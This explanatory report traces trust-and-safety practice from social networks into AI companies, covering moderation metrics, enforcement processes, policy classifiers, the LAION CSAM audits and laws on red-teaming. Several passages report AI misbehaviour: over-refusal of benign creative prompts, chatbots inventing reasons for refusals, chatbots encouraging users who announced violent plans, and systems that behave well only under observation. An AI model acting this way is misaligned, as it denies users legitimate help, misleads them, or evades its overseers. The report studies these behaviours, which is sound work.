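Meta changed its enforcement threshold in January 2025, when it scaled back automatic detection. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the company reported that its moderation mistakes had fallen by half, while violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook. Social Media Today reported that the prevalence of nudity and of violent and graphic content rose on both Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter. The totals alone cannot establish whether users were better off, because that depends on how one weighs a wrongly deleted post against an unwanted violent video.

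Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate, stating that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because the first compares mistakes with removals, while the second compares them with everything posted, which was hundreds of billions of items. At that scale, 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million. Meta also reported that the number of wrongful removals more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

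In 2019, a group of independent experts asked Facebook to publish precision and recall, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Such measures have remained rare in companies' transparency reports. Meta first gave a worldwide precision figure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Its staff calculate precision by labelling a sample of decisions. The company acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people label the same item and a third decide if they disagree.

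### What 43 experts expect from generative AI

Generative AI changes both the volume of abuse and the tools for dealing with it. The best evidence of how specialists see this comes from the workshops that Kelley and colleagues ran between March 2024 and January 2025 in Dublin, London, Singapore and San Francisco. They held one six-hour workshop for each of the study's five fields, with eight to ten experts at each. The experts came from 15 countries and from universities, charities and law enforcement as well as companies, so not all of them were platform staff. Participants wrote down memorable experiences with generative AI, predicted changes over the next year or two, discussed attackers, and wrote short stories about the future. The researchers then coded the transcripts, cards and stories for common themes.

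Participants in every field thought that generative AI helps attackers work faster and with less skill. A romance scammer who used to message a few victims personally can now supervise a dashboard of chatbots. Teenagers can use "nudification" apps on photographs of classmates. Extremists generate landscapes containing hidden fragments of propaganda that followers recognise but moderation software misses. A child-safety expert described seeing new, almost photorealistic images of a woman whose childhood abuse many people in the room already knew about. An expert on extremism mentioned chatbots that were not built to radicalise anyone but had encouraged users who announced plans for an attack, because they were designed to be supportive.

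Defenders also expected language models to help them. The models might moderate content in languages for which a company has no staff, group photographs of the same child for investigators, or trace the accounts and payments behind a scam. They might also spare moderators the worst images. But one participant feared that executives would see cheap software handling the obvious hate speech, fail to understand the subtler cases that still needed people, and dismiss the moderators. Another pointed out that easy cases are useful for training new moderators, and that banning someone can be satisfying.

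Experts' expectations differed more across fields than the common themes suggest. Child-safety experts thought that generated images would overwhelm a defence built on hash lists. Scam experts expected both scammers and defenders to gain from AI, leaving the balance between them about the same. Election specialists thought they were already losing to false stories and well-funded governments, and that AI might make only a modest difference. If these experts are right, a company cannot simply reuse its response to one kind of abuse for another.

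The study is better evidence of what these experts believed than of what is happening. Each field had only one group, so the findings on scams come from nine people in Singapore. The researchers chose some participants through personal contacts. Four of the five authors work at Google, which makes generative AI, and the workshops took place in its offices. The design also favoured the main finding that AI empowers both sides. The researchers first had participants discuss how attackers might use generative AI, then asked them for optimistic stories in which it reduces harm. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers, but think open discussion and the experts' existing opinions made up for it. The specific incidents participants described are more persuasive than their general optimism about defence, much of which concerned tools that did not yet exist.

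### Institutional injustice and rare catastrophe

Suppose landlords use a screening program that rejects applicants from one district twice as often as equally reliable applicants from elsewhere. A moderator would have trouble finding the abuse, because no user has broken a rule and each rejection may look defensible on its own. The injustice is in the overall pattern and in the institutions that benefit from it, which is where the ethics camp would look first. The 24 abuse types that François and colleagues list all describe things users might do, and none covers discrimination by the service itself.

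Trust and safety professionals recognise that harm falls unevenly. TSPA tells them to consider how race, sex, age, disability and poverty affect the harm abuse causes. But injustice in their own enforcement can go unnoticed in their usual metrics. Suppose 5% of the posts a company removes are in one language, and only 60% of those removals are correct. If 92.6% of its other removals are correct, its overall precision is still 91%. This is a realistic worry, since Stamos notes that the Oversight Board has documented excessive removal of Palestinian, Armenian and Ethiopian content. Ong likewise warns in the essay for the Integrity Institute that focusing on visible, immediate harm can worsen diffuse, delayed harm.

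The ethics camp's approach also has a gap. An audit might lead to changes in the landlords' program, but it would do little about a fraudster who gets around each new rule within a day. Somebody has to track what the fraudster does next, and structural analysis offers no method for this.

Rare catastrophes pose a different problem for trust and safety. In principle, they can be ranked by severity and likelihood like other harms. For example, a one in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. But that probability can't be estimated from a random sample of conversations, and an event that has never happened has a measured prevalence of zero. The enforcement sequence also relies on learning from cases, which is little use if the first case is a disaster. Stamos asks students whether their metrics will account for "rare, important failures".

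False alarms also become a greater problem. If only ten of the 100 million conversations concerned building a biological weapon, the illustrative classifier would produce more than 10,000 false alarms for each conversation it correctly flagged. A company might reasonably prefer to refuse the whole subject, but it would then refuse to help innocent users too. Kelley and colleagues describe a small version of this problem, in which a model that avoids all topics related to children becomes useless to the experts who protect them.

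Misalignment fits even less well, because there may be no offender to warn or ban. The supportive chatbots that encouraged attackers are an intermediate case. A trust and safety team could treat their behaviour as a product defect, write a rule about it and test the next version. That works if the fault appears in ordinary use and the early cases do limited damage. Many in the AI safety camp fear systems that behave well under observation and cause harm only later. A low complaint rate would not show that such a system is safe.

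Concentrating on catastrophe also neglects ordinary scams and harassment, which hurt large numbers of people every day but look negligible in a ranking that includes human extinction. Some of the 43 experts resented this. One participant in the hate and harassment workshop complained that money was going into plans for artificial general intelligence while present problems were underfunded. An expert on extremism regretted dwelling on what AI might do later when people were already clearly being hurt. But the same expert predicted that AI would soon make it easy to produce 3D-printed weapons, and wrote a story in which the police use an audio deepfake to break up a terrorist cell that has a bioweapon.

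## How the work and its staff moved into AI companies

### Careers that began on platforms

In 2010 Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook were deleting posts by hand, working from a one-page checklist of forbidden material. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* recounts that Willner then began drafting the community standards, which grew to hundreds of pages. Thousands of moderators, most of them working for outside firms, came to enforce them. Willner later ran community policy at Airbnb. By late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, he was working on policy for OpenAI, where he served as head of trust and safety. He has since co-founded Zentropi, which makes content moderation software, according to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

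Willner's work at Facebook left him with a low opinion of human moderation. Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, reproduced a Harvard talk in which Willner described twelve employees who had spent a year reporting CSAM to NCMEC. When Facebook asked them to decide independently which images to report, they agreed only about 40% of the time. Contractors in India, told to remove anything sexually explicit, took down photographs of people kissing and holding hands. Willner concluded that the public argues too much about the values behind the rules and too little about whether anyone can apply the rules consistently. These are one man's recollections, years later, and the test was very small, but they explain why he wanted language models to sort the content.

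Jacob Klein made a similar move. He worked on threat intelligence at Google, built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and now heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran civic integrity at Meta from 2015 to 2021, now works with Willner at Zentropi. Three careers are too few to show how many people made the move, and conferences tend to publish biographies of those who did well out of it.

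Low-paid work also moved into AI companies, along with social media's division between well-paid policy staff and contract workers abroad. Just Security cites a January 2023 TIME investigation, which found that OpenAI had used an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label tens of thousands of pieces of content, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. The labels were used to train software to filter out such content.

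AI companies did not always keep the name "trust and safety". Coinbase called Klein's organisation Trust and Safety, while Anthropic calls its counterpart Safeguards. This matters for the third test, whether members use the group's name for themselves. Someone who moves from trust and safety into a job as a "safeguards analyst" may still go to TrustCon, but a newcomer hired straight into that job has less reason to.

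### Safeguards, alignment and ethics teams

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team with specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Klein's organisation at Coinbase had nearly the same mix. Anthropic's team writes the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, and builds the systems that detect violations. When it drafts a rule, it considers the likelihood and scale of misuse, much as a platform would. It also considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to people's autonomy.

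Alignment is a separate team. Anthropic's *Alignment* says the team's researchers study the risks of AI models and look for ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. According to Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments, they and the Frontier Red Team also publish research on possible future dangers, such as AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Societal Impacts is probably the closest to a responsible-AI team. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team studies how AI affects the way people think, work and relate to one another.

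The division of labour does not follow the two camps. Safeguards tests models for racial, religious and political bias, which concerns the ethics camp, and for whether they would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, which concerns the safety camp. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was recruiting analysts to prevent such help. The Safeguards Research Team develops ways to monitor models for misalignment as well as misuse. Announcing the team on the Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic said it would work closely with the wider Safeguards organisation. A fraud investigator at Anthropic may therefore work in the same department as someone who worries about models deceiving their developers.

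OpenAI has put its safety teams under research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that they would answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, had worked on model alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left the same month after less than a year at the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less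 than a year after joining* (2026).

Safety staff who work close to the people training a model have a better chance of getting a rule built into the model. They also answer to managers who are responsible for making models more capable, which could make it harder for them to argue for delaying a launch.

### OpenAI's enforcement process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) explains how the company handles users who may be planning violence. The sequence of steps would look familiar to anyone who had worked at a social network.

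| Step | What OpenAI does | What a social platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Bans threats, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get round safeguards | Publishes community standards |
| Refusal | Trains the model to refuse instructions or planning that would enable violence | Has no close equivalent, though it may block an upload |
| Detection | Runs classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists | Runs similar software and also takes reports from users |
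| Review | Has trained staff read the flagged conversation, what surrounds it, and the user's behaviour over time | Has moderators judge most items quickly against detailed guidance |
| Decision | Finds a violation, escalates the case, or dismisses it | Does the same |
| Penalty | Disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones | Chooses among deletion, warnings, strikes, suspension and bans |
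| Appeal | Reviews the decision if the user appeals | Does the same |
| Escalation | Investigates serious cases in depth and sometimes contacts the police | Does the same |
| Revision | Changes the model, the detection tools and the criteria for review | Changes the rules and the tools |

The review step differs more than the table can show. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, explain that platforms write black-and-white rules for frontline reviewers and mostly forbid them to use discretion, because thousands of people have to reach the same answer. Only a small escalation team may consider context. OpenAI asks its reviewers to consider intent and nuance from the start. If a teenager writes that she will kill her brother for eating her lunch, a platform moderator might see only that sentence, but an OpenAI reviewer can see that she spent the previous hour on her chemistry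 homework, and dismiss the flag. This should prevent some mistakes, but it takes longer, and the reviewer has to read much of a child's private conversation even when nothing is wrong.

Penalties look harsher as well. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately for a bannable offence, and it describes its policy on assisting violence as zero tolerance. Anthropic's list includes warnings, with termination for severe cases. OpenAI's April statement is good evidence of how the company designed the process, but it shows little about how well the process works because it gives no figures for how many accounts are flagged, banned or restored. OpenAI also did not say whether the "trained personnel" are employees or contractors.

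### A romance scam in Cambodia

Investigators can detect some abuse only by connecting many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such case, which the company named Operation Date Bait. The scammers were very likely in Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and aimed them on social media at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram.

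There, human scammers and automated messages took over. The victim joined a fake dating site and met a "mentor", who pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last: a VIP card, support for a "chosen girl" in a competition, a hotel deposit. At the end the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid all he could. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200. (OpenAI's caption gives $12,000, apparently a slip.)

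OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer. Its investigators organised the case by actor and behaviour, the same distinction that Stamos teaches for social media. They could see things that investigators at a social network rarely see, because the scam gang used ChatGPT for its office work. Chinese-speaking supervisors used it to translate instructions for Indonesian-speaking staff, and someone asked for daily reports estimating how much more each victim would pay. A few users said openly what they did, for instance by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

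OpenAI could do less to stop the scam, because the advertisements ran on other companies' services, the conversations took place on Telegram, and the money went through banks and digital wallets. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason the scam reached people. Its estimate that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month rests mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. The company acknowledges that it could not verify their claims, and people who report their takings to a boss have reason to exaggerate.

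Anthropic's investigators follow much the same routine as a platform's fraud team. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, improve the classifiers and policies, and share what they learned with governments and others.

### Rules and appeals at 14 AI tools

Most people who run into enforcement are not scammers. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what ordinary users encounter. They collected the policies of 14 text and image tools from US companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, in September and December 2024. They coded these policies for what each company forbids, how it finds violations and what it does about them. They also ran a keyword search of Reddit forums about six of the tools,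 which produced 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 concerned moderation of creative work. They analysed a random sample of 130 of these, with 3,839 comments.

The companies had modelled their policies on those of online communities, and the policies covered broadly the same topics. All 14 banned jailbreaking. Seven mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review. Users had little part in enforcement. Only five tools explained how to report bad output for reasons other than copyright, and only five clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action. Most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, so a user whose prompt had been wrongly blocked usually had no way to appeal.

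Gao and colleagues found examples on Reddit of all six tools blocking malicious requests, which some users welcomed. But users of five tools complained about false alarms. ChatGPT's image generator rejected "headshot", a common word for a portrait photograph. Microsoft's Copilot blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, but then drew the wedding of two other superheroes. Rules on violence repeatedly blocked writers of horror and fantasy. When users asked a chatbot why it had refused, it often made up a reason. One person waited five months to recover a banned account, and another became so nervous about warnings that they stopped using the tool.

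People tend to post on Reddit when something has annoyed them, so the study cannot show how often the tools make mistakes. The companies have also changed their products since 2024. The finding about appeals is more reliable because it comes from the companies' own policies. By April 2026 OpenAI was telling users they could appeal enforcement decisions, though it did not say how long appeals take or how often they succeed.

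### Moderating a model instead of its users

Social networks host posts that other people write, but an AI company's own model generates the content, so the company can prevent harmful material instead of removing it afterward. Before the 2024 US election, for example, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for campaign images, according to a report that Gao and colleagues cite. However, responsibility is harder to assign, because output is partly random and an innocent prompt can produce a forbidden image. The companies behind 12 of the 14 tools nevertheless held users responsible for what the model produced. A social network can make that argument about a post fairly easily, but it is much weaker for a company whose own model generated the content.

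Strangers can see and report a post on a social network, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and a user who wanted instructions for a crime will not complain about getting them. Social networks have the same problem with private groups that trade drugs, but for chatbots it extends to nearly the whole service. Software has to find almost all misuse, and checking what it finds means looking into private conversations. Anthropic tries to reduce the intrusion with a tool that sorts conversations into broad topics. For some risks, it also uses software to summarise each interaction and then examine the summaries together, which might reveal an influence operation even if each request looked harmless.

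The biggest change is that staff can train the model to follow their rules, which a policy writer at Facebook could never do with two billion users. At Anthropic, Safeguards staff discuss with the training teams how Claude should behave. They can ask for changes to the reward model, which scores answers during training, or to the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives with each conversation. For conversations about self-harm, they took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with care and not simply refuse. They can also intervene during a conversation. If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, it can trigger extra instructions that steer the answer.

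Willner has argued that training and moderation are similar. For the user, though, a trained rule is harder to challenge than a written one. A moderator's decision refers to a clause that someone can quote in an appeal, while a refusal that comes from training may not correspond to any clause. As the Reddit users discovered, the model's explanations of its own refusals are also unreliable.

Other firms build products on these models. The flirtatious receptionist in Date Bait reached victims through a business customer's access to OpenAI's models. The AI company may see the text exchanged through such a product but know little about the product or its users, and banning the customer firm also cuts off its honest users. Protection can be weaker too. For example, the image matching for CSAM that Anthropic describes runs on Anthropic's own products. Anyone can download and run an open-weight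 model, so there is no account to ban. Developers who use one have to do their own moderation and need tools for it.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A traditional classifier enforces a rule without being given its text. It learns to imitate the labels that people have assigned to thousands of examples. If the company changes the rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. Willner complained in his Harvard talk that platforms' automation therefore often lags behind their official policy.

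A developer can give a language model a written policy and an item to judge, and the model decides whether the policy covers the item. To change the rule, the developer edits the policy. Zentropi used this method to build a labeller that detects requests to undress people in photographs, and its makers described the labeller in Tech Policy Press. It flags both blunt commands like "strip" and euphemisms like "show their natural state". It ignores a request for a new picture of a fictional character, because the policy covers only changes to existing images of real people.

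OpenAI promoted the use of GPT-4 for content moderation in August 2023, when its own tests showed that the model labelled content about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced moderators. Two years later it was using an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which engineers had trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced an open-weight version in two sizes, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Because reasoning takes time and computing power, in areas such as biology OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant material, and Safety Reasoner reads only that. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. The company often begins a launch with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how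 people use the product.

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both scores are low partly because the model must judge each item under several policies at once, and one error counts as failure. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

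Zentropi's model, CoPE, omits the reasoning to run faster. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted a model small enough to check everything on a busy service, because moderation brings in no revenue and its staff rarely get first choice of hardware. Their main idea was to train it on contradictory examples. For instance, a post that quotes a racial slur to condemn it violates a policy that bans the word altogether, but not one that bans only attacks on people. The training data includes the post with both policies and the correct answer for each, so the model cannot rely on memorising posts and has to learn to apply the policy.

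The second generation of CoPE came out in May 2026. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reports an average F1 score of 0.81 across seven kinds of content. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 0.78, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.75. The first CoPE had already reached 0.80. Zentropi ran the comparison on its own policies and data, and language models helped produce the answer key, so differences this small do not establish which model is best. The new model's precision on violent content was 0.70, so three flags in ten were wrong. The share of wrong flags would be much higher in live traffic, where real cases are far rarer than in a test set. Zentropi advises against using the model without human review for high-stakes decisions.

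In 2024 Willner also hoped that language models would explain their decisions by pointing to the relevant clause. CoPE outputs only a 1 or a 0, so a company that wants explanations has to pay for a slower model, at least for the difficult cases. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, similarly recommends using fast classifiers for the first pass and reasoning models for the harder cases.

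These tools also change which skills are scarce. If a model can apply any clear policy, a company needs fewer people to label examples and more people who can write precise policies, as trust and safety policy staff have done for years. ROOST now hosts "policy packs" that smaller services can copy. OpenAI contributed a set on protecting teenagers, introduced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), and the Christchurch Call Foundation contributed one on terrorist content.

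### The gap that TrustCon discussed in 2024

At a July 2024 TrustCon session called "Trust & Safety x Responsible AI: Bridging the Gap", Willner said that the two communities had more contact than before but that their safety practices still did not fit together. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said there was plenty of research on AI safety but little practical experience of how people would exploit AI products. In *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Callegari wrote that a team assembling training data, for example, might not know the established procedures for handling illegal material. Henry Ajder, an AI expert, cautioned in the same article that only some of the lessons from social media would carry over.

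Chowdhury's complaint is the most outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic now employ investigators who study real abuse, and both companies publish cases. AI companies also take part in shared institutions. In February 2025, OpenAI and Google founded ROOST with Discord and Roblox, which have long run their own trust and safety teams. Anthropic joined the counter-terrorism forum GIFCT the same year. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* claims that many of the challenges of "safe" AI are ones integrity workers have faced for years.

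That claim is convincing for scams, harassment and extremist propaganda. It is less convincing for measurement, where ROOST's members still complain that they have no reliable benchmarks for comparing safety classifiers. The 2024 session was about responsible AI, so it largely did not address the fear of losing control over AI. The new tools have a similar limit. They judge text and images well enough to be useful, but Zentropi warns that CoPE is not yet optimised for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent can do damage through a series of actions without writing anything that breaks a content policy.

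## What child-safety specialists bring to AI

Child protection is the part of trust and safety most likely to pass the first of the four tests, which requires a concern and a method that neither camp shares. The concern alone is weak evidence, since nearly everyone opposes the sexual abuse of children. The method is easier to judge, because critics of AI bias and a trust and safety specialist examined the same family of image datasets two years apart.

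### Two audits of LAION's image datasets

LAION, a German nonprofit, compiles links to pictures on the web, along with their captions, so that developers can train image models on them. Its LAION-400M dataset, released in 2021, contained about 414 million pairs of links and captions.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, first tested LAION's online search page. The ordinary search terms "Aunty", "Mummy", "Latina" and "Asian" all returned images from pornographic websites, and some of the results depicted rape. Because the search software could have been at fault rather than the data, they also downloaded the captions and web addresses. They counted how many captions containing "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and things), "Nun" or "Latina" also included one of seven words such as "porn", "sex" or "hot". The share was 34% for "Desi" (11,782 of 34,516), 28% for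 "Latina" and 16% for "Nun". LAION had put the share of such material in the whole dataset below 1%, and its own filter had marked only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" entries as unsafe.

The percentages are weak evidence. "Hot" and "adult" often appear in innocent text, and if the search matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught every "photo" and "hotel". Birhane and colleagues concede that proper filtering needs far better techniques than theirs. The results from the search page are better evidence because they don't depend on the word list. Birhane and colleagues mainly criticized developers for scraping whatever the web offered, trusting that quantity would make up for poor quality, and leaving other people to deal with the consequences.

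LAION did not withdraw the dataset. In 2022 it released LAION-5B, with more than five billion links, and developers used parts of it to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion.

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wanted to know whether LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He explained in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that he had worked on child safety before moving to Stanford, where he built tools for analysing social media. He could not search the captions for suspicious words and look at the matching pictures, because downloading them could have been a crime. Captions would have been a poor guide anyway, since they rarely give a child's age.

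Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used hash matching, similarity searches and classifiers. According to a 404 Media report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Thiel started with the entries that LAION's own software had rated unsafe and ran their links through PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs a tip line and is allowed to handle such material, checked the matches. Thiel then looked for other entries that closely resembled the confirmed ones. Software can reduce each picture to a list of numbers describing its content, and similar pictures have similar numbers, so the search could find abuse images that were not yet on any hash list. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view the material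 and sent the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre.

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, according to Gizmodo, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. The suspected instances made up roughly one entry in 1.5 million. The true number was probably higher, because Thiel began with entries that LAION's filter had flagged, and Birhane and colleagues had already given reasons to distrust that filter.

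LAION took its datasets offline the same week. It told Bloomberg it had a "zero tolerance policy" for illegal content, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) recounts, although developers had been pointing out such images in online forums since April. Thiel also wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. Fortune (2023) quoted him urging legitimate websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, and he singled out Civitai, a site where users share image models. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION had removed 2,236 links after comparing its data with lists from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has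 them taken down.

The second audit had more effect mainly because of the law. A dataset full of degrading pictures of women is embarrassing, but one containing CSAM could put everyone who has downloaded the pictures at risk of prosecution. Removing 2,236 links, however, does not address what Birhane and colleagues saw when they searched for "Latina". Each audit found a problem that the other could easily have missed.

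A capable engineer from either camp could run a similarity search as Thiel did, but would lack access to the hash lists, a partner who may lawfully look at the matches, and knowledge of what to do with a confirmed one. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection has since applied the same expertise to NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting explicit content. Image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be child abuse or other harmful material, so some researchers had evidently been using abuse images to build safety tools without knowing it.

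### Why testing a model can be a crime

Developers look for weaknesses in a model by red teaming, which means attacking it as a hostile user would. For most risks, the company is the main obstacle for outside testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes usage policies that forbid the prompts testers need to try, and testers who break these policies can lose their accounts. A company can remove this obstacle by promising not to punish honest research.

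No company can make that promise about CSAM. A tester who asks an image generator for an illegal picture and gets one may have committed the offence that the test was meant to prevent. This is unusual even among severe risks. Someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon ends up with dangerous text but no weapon.

Companies therefore test indirectly. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends lawful substitutes, chosen with help from people who know how offenders behave. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, argues that a model that can depict both children and naked adults can probably combine the two. A developer could test for each ability separately without producing an illegal image.

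Removing one of the two subjects from the training data, as the same reasoning suggests, may not be enough. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, quotes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University, whose team tested this with a harmless stand-in. After they filtered out about 94% of the training images of children, the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary, but they are a reason not to treat a filtered dataset as proof that a model is safe. Researchers have also tried to build models that resist being retrained for abuse, but those methods often require practice on the forbidden task, which the law again makes difficult.

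### Authorised testers in Britain

British ministers accepted that the law was hindering AI safety testing. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. He proposed a legal defence for government-approved testers. The government named AI developers and the IWF as candidates for approval in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

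Parliament included the measure in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026. Sections 111 and 112, which took effect on 29 June, allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that create the defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations in draft, under the procedure set out in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make it a crime to break the conditions. A developer who produced an illegal image before all these steps were complete could not rely on the new defence.

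The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model built or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Under section 112, the testing defence can cover this offence, so an authorised tester could examine the models that offenders sell to one another as well as mainstream products.

The Act permits testing but does not require it, so a company can choose not to find out what its model can do. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners were already asking for more when the government announced the plan.

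### The position in the United States

US federal law had no equivalent when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law on CSAM, but a tester there could still face federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which would protect testers from prosecution if they stay within set limits. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw the promise.

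The restriction also limits specialists. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if the legal risks were clearer. Engineers working on spam can look at a model's mistakes the same day, but when one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for comments from partners who are legally allowed to store and view the material.

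A safe harbour might attract offenders who pose as trust and safety staff. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but also an auditor like Thiel, whom LAION had not hired. Pfefferkorn has encountered the objection in Congress that such a law would help large technology companies when they deserve punishment. In July 2026 the Tech Coalition was still telling companies to test lawful content and asking policymakers for a legal environment that allows robust testing.

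### Safety by Design

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human persuaded ten companies to adopt principles called Safety by Design. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Under these principles, developers should remove CSAM from training data, keep pictures of children apart from sexual content involving adults, and stress-test the model before release. Sites should assess other people's models before hosting them. After release, companies should remove models and services that offenders use to make or alter images of children.

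The list included two companies connected to Thiel's audit. Civitai was the site he had singled out, and Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion.

Later evidence is limited. Civitai and Metaphysic agreed to publish progress reports through Thorn every three months, and the first appeared in September 2024. Both companies are much smaller than most of the other signatories, and such reports rely mainly on what a company chooses to disclose. Mithani found a year later that few companies would discuss testing for CSAM in public, possibly because they feared legal trouble. Anthropic's blog post about its work on the principles did not explain how it tests, and a spokesperson said only that in-house experts do the testing. The commitments have probably influenced what engineers remove from training data, but outsiders cannot check whether they have made the models harder to abuse, partly because of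 the testing laws.

### What the reporting figures count

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with NCMEC's CyberTipline between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That was 69% more reports than in the same months of 2025, when it filed 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces.

The 69% rise in reports does not show that abuse on OpenAI's services rose by the same amount. As with counts of removed posts, more users or better detection can raise the total, and OpenAI does not give the number of uploads and conversations it checked. It also says that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case. A report may also concern an old photograph that somebody uploaded, so the total is not a count of images that OpenAI's models produced.

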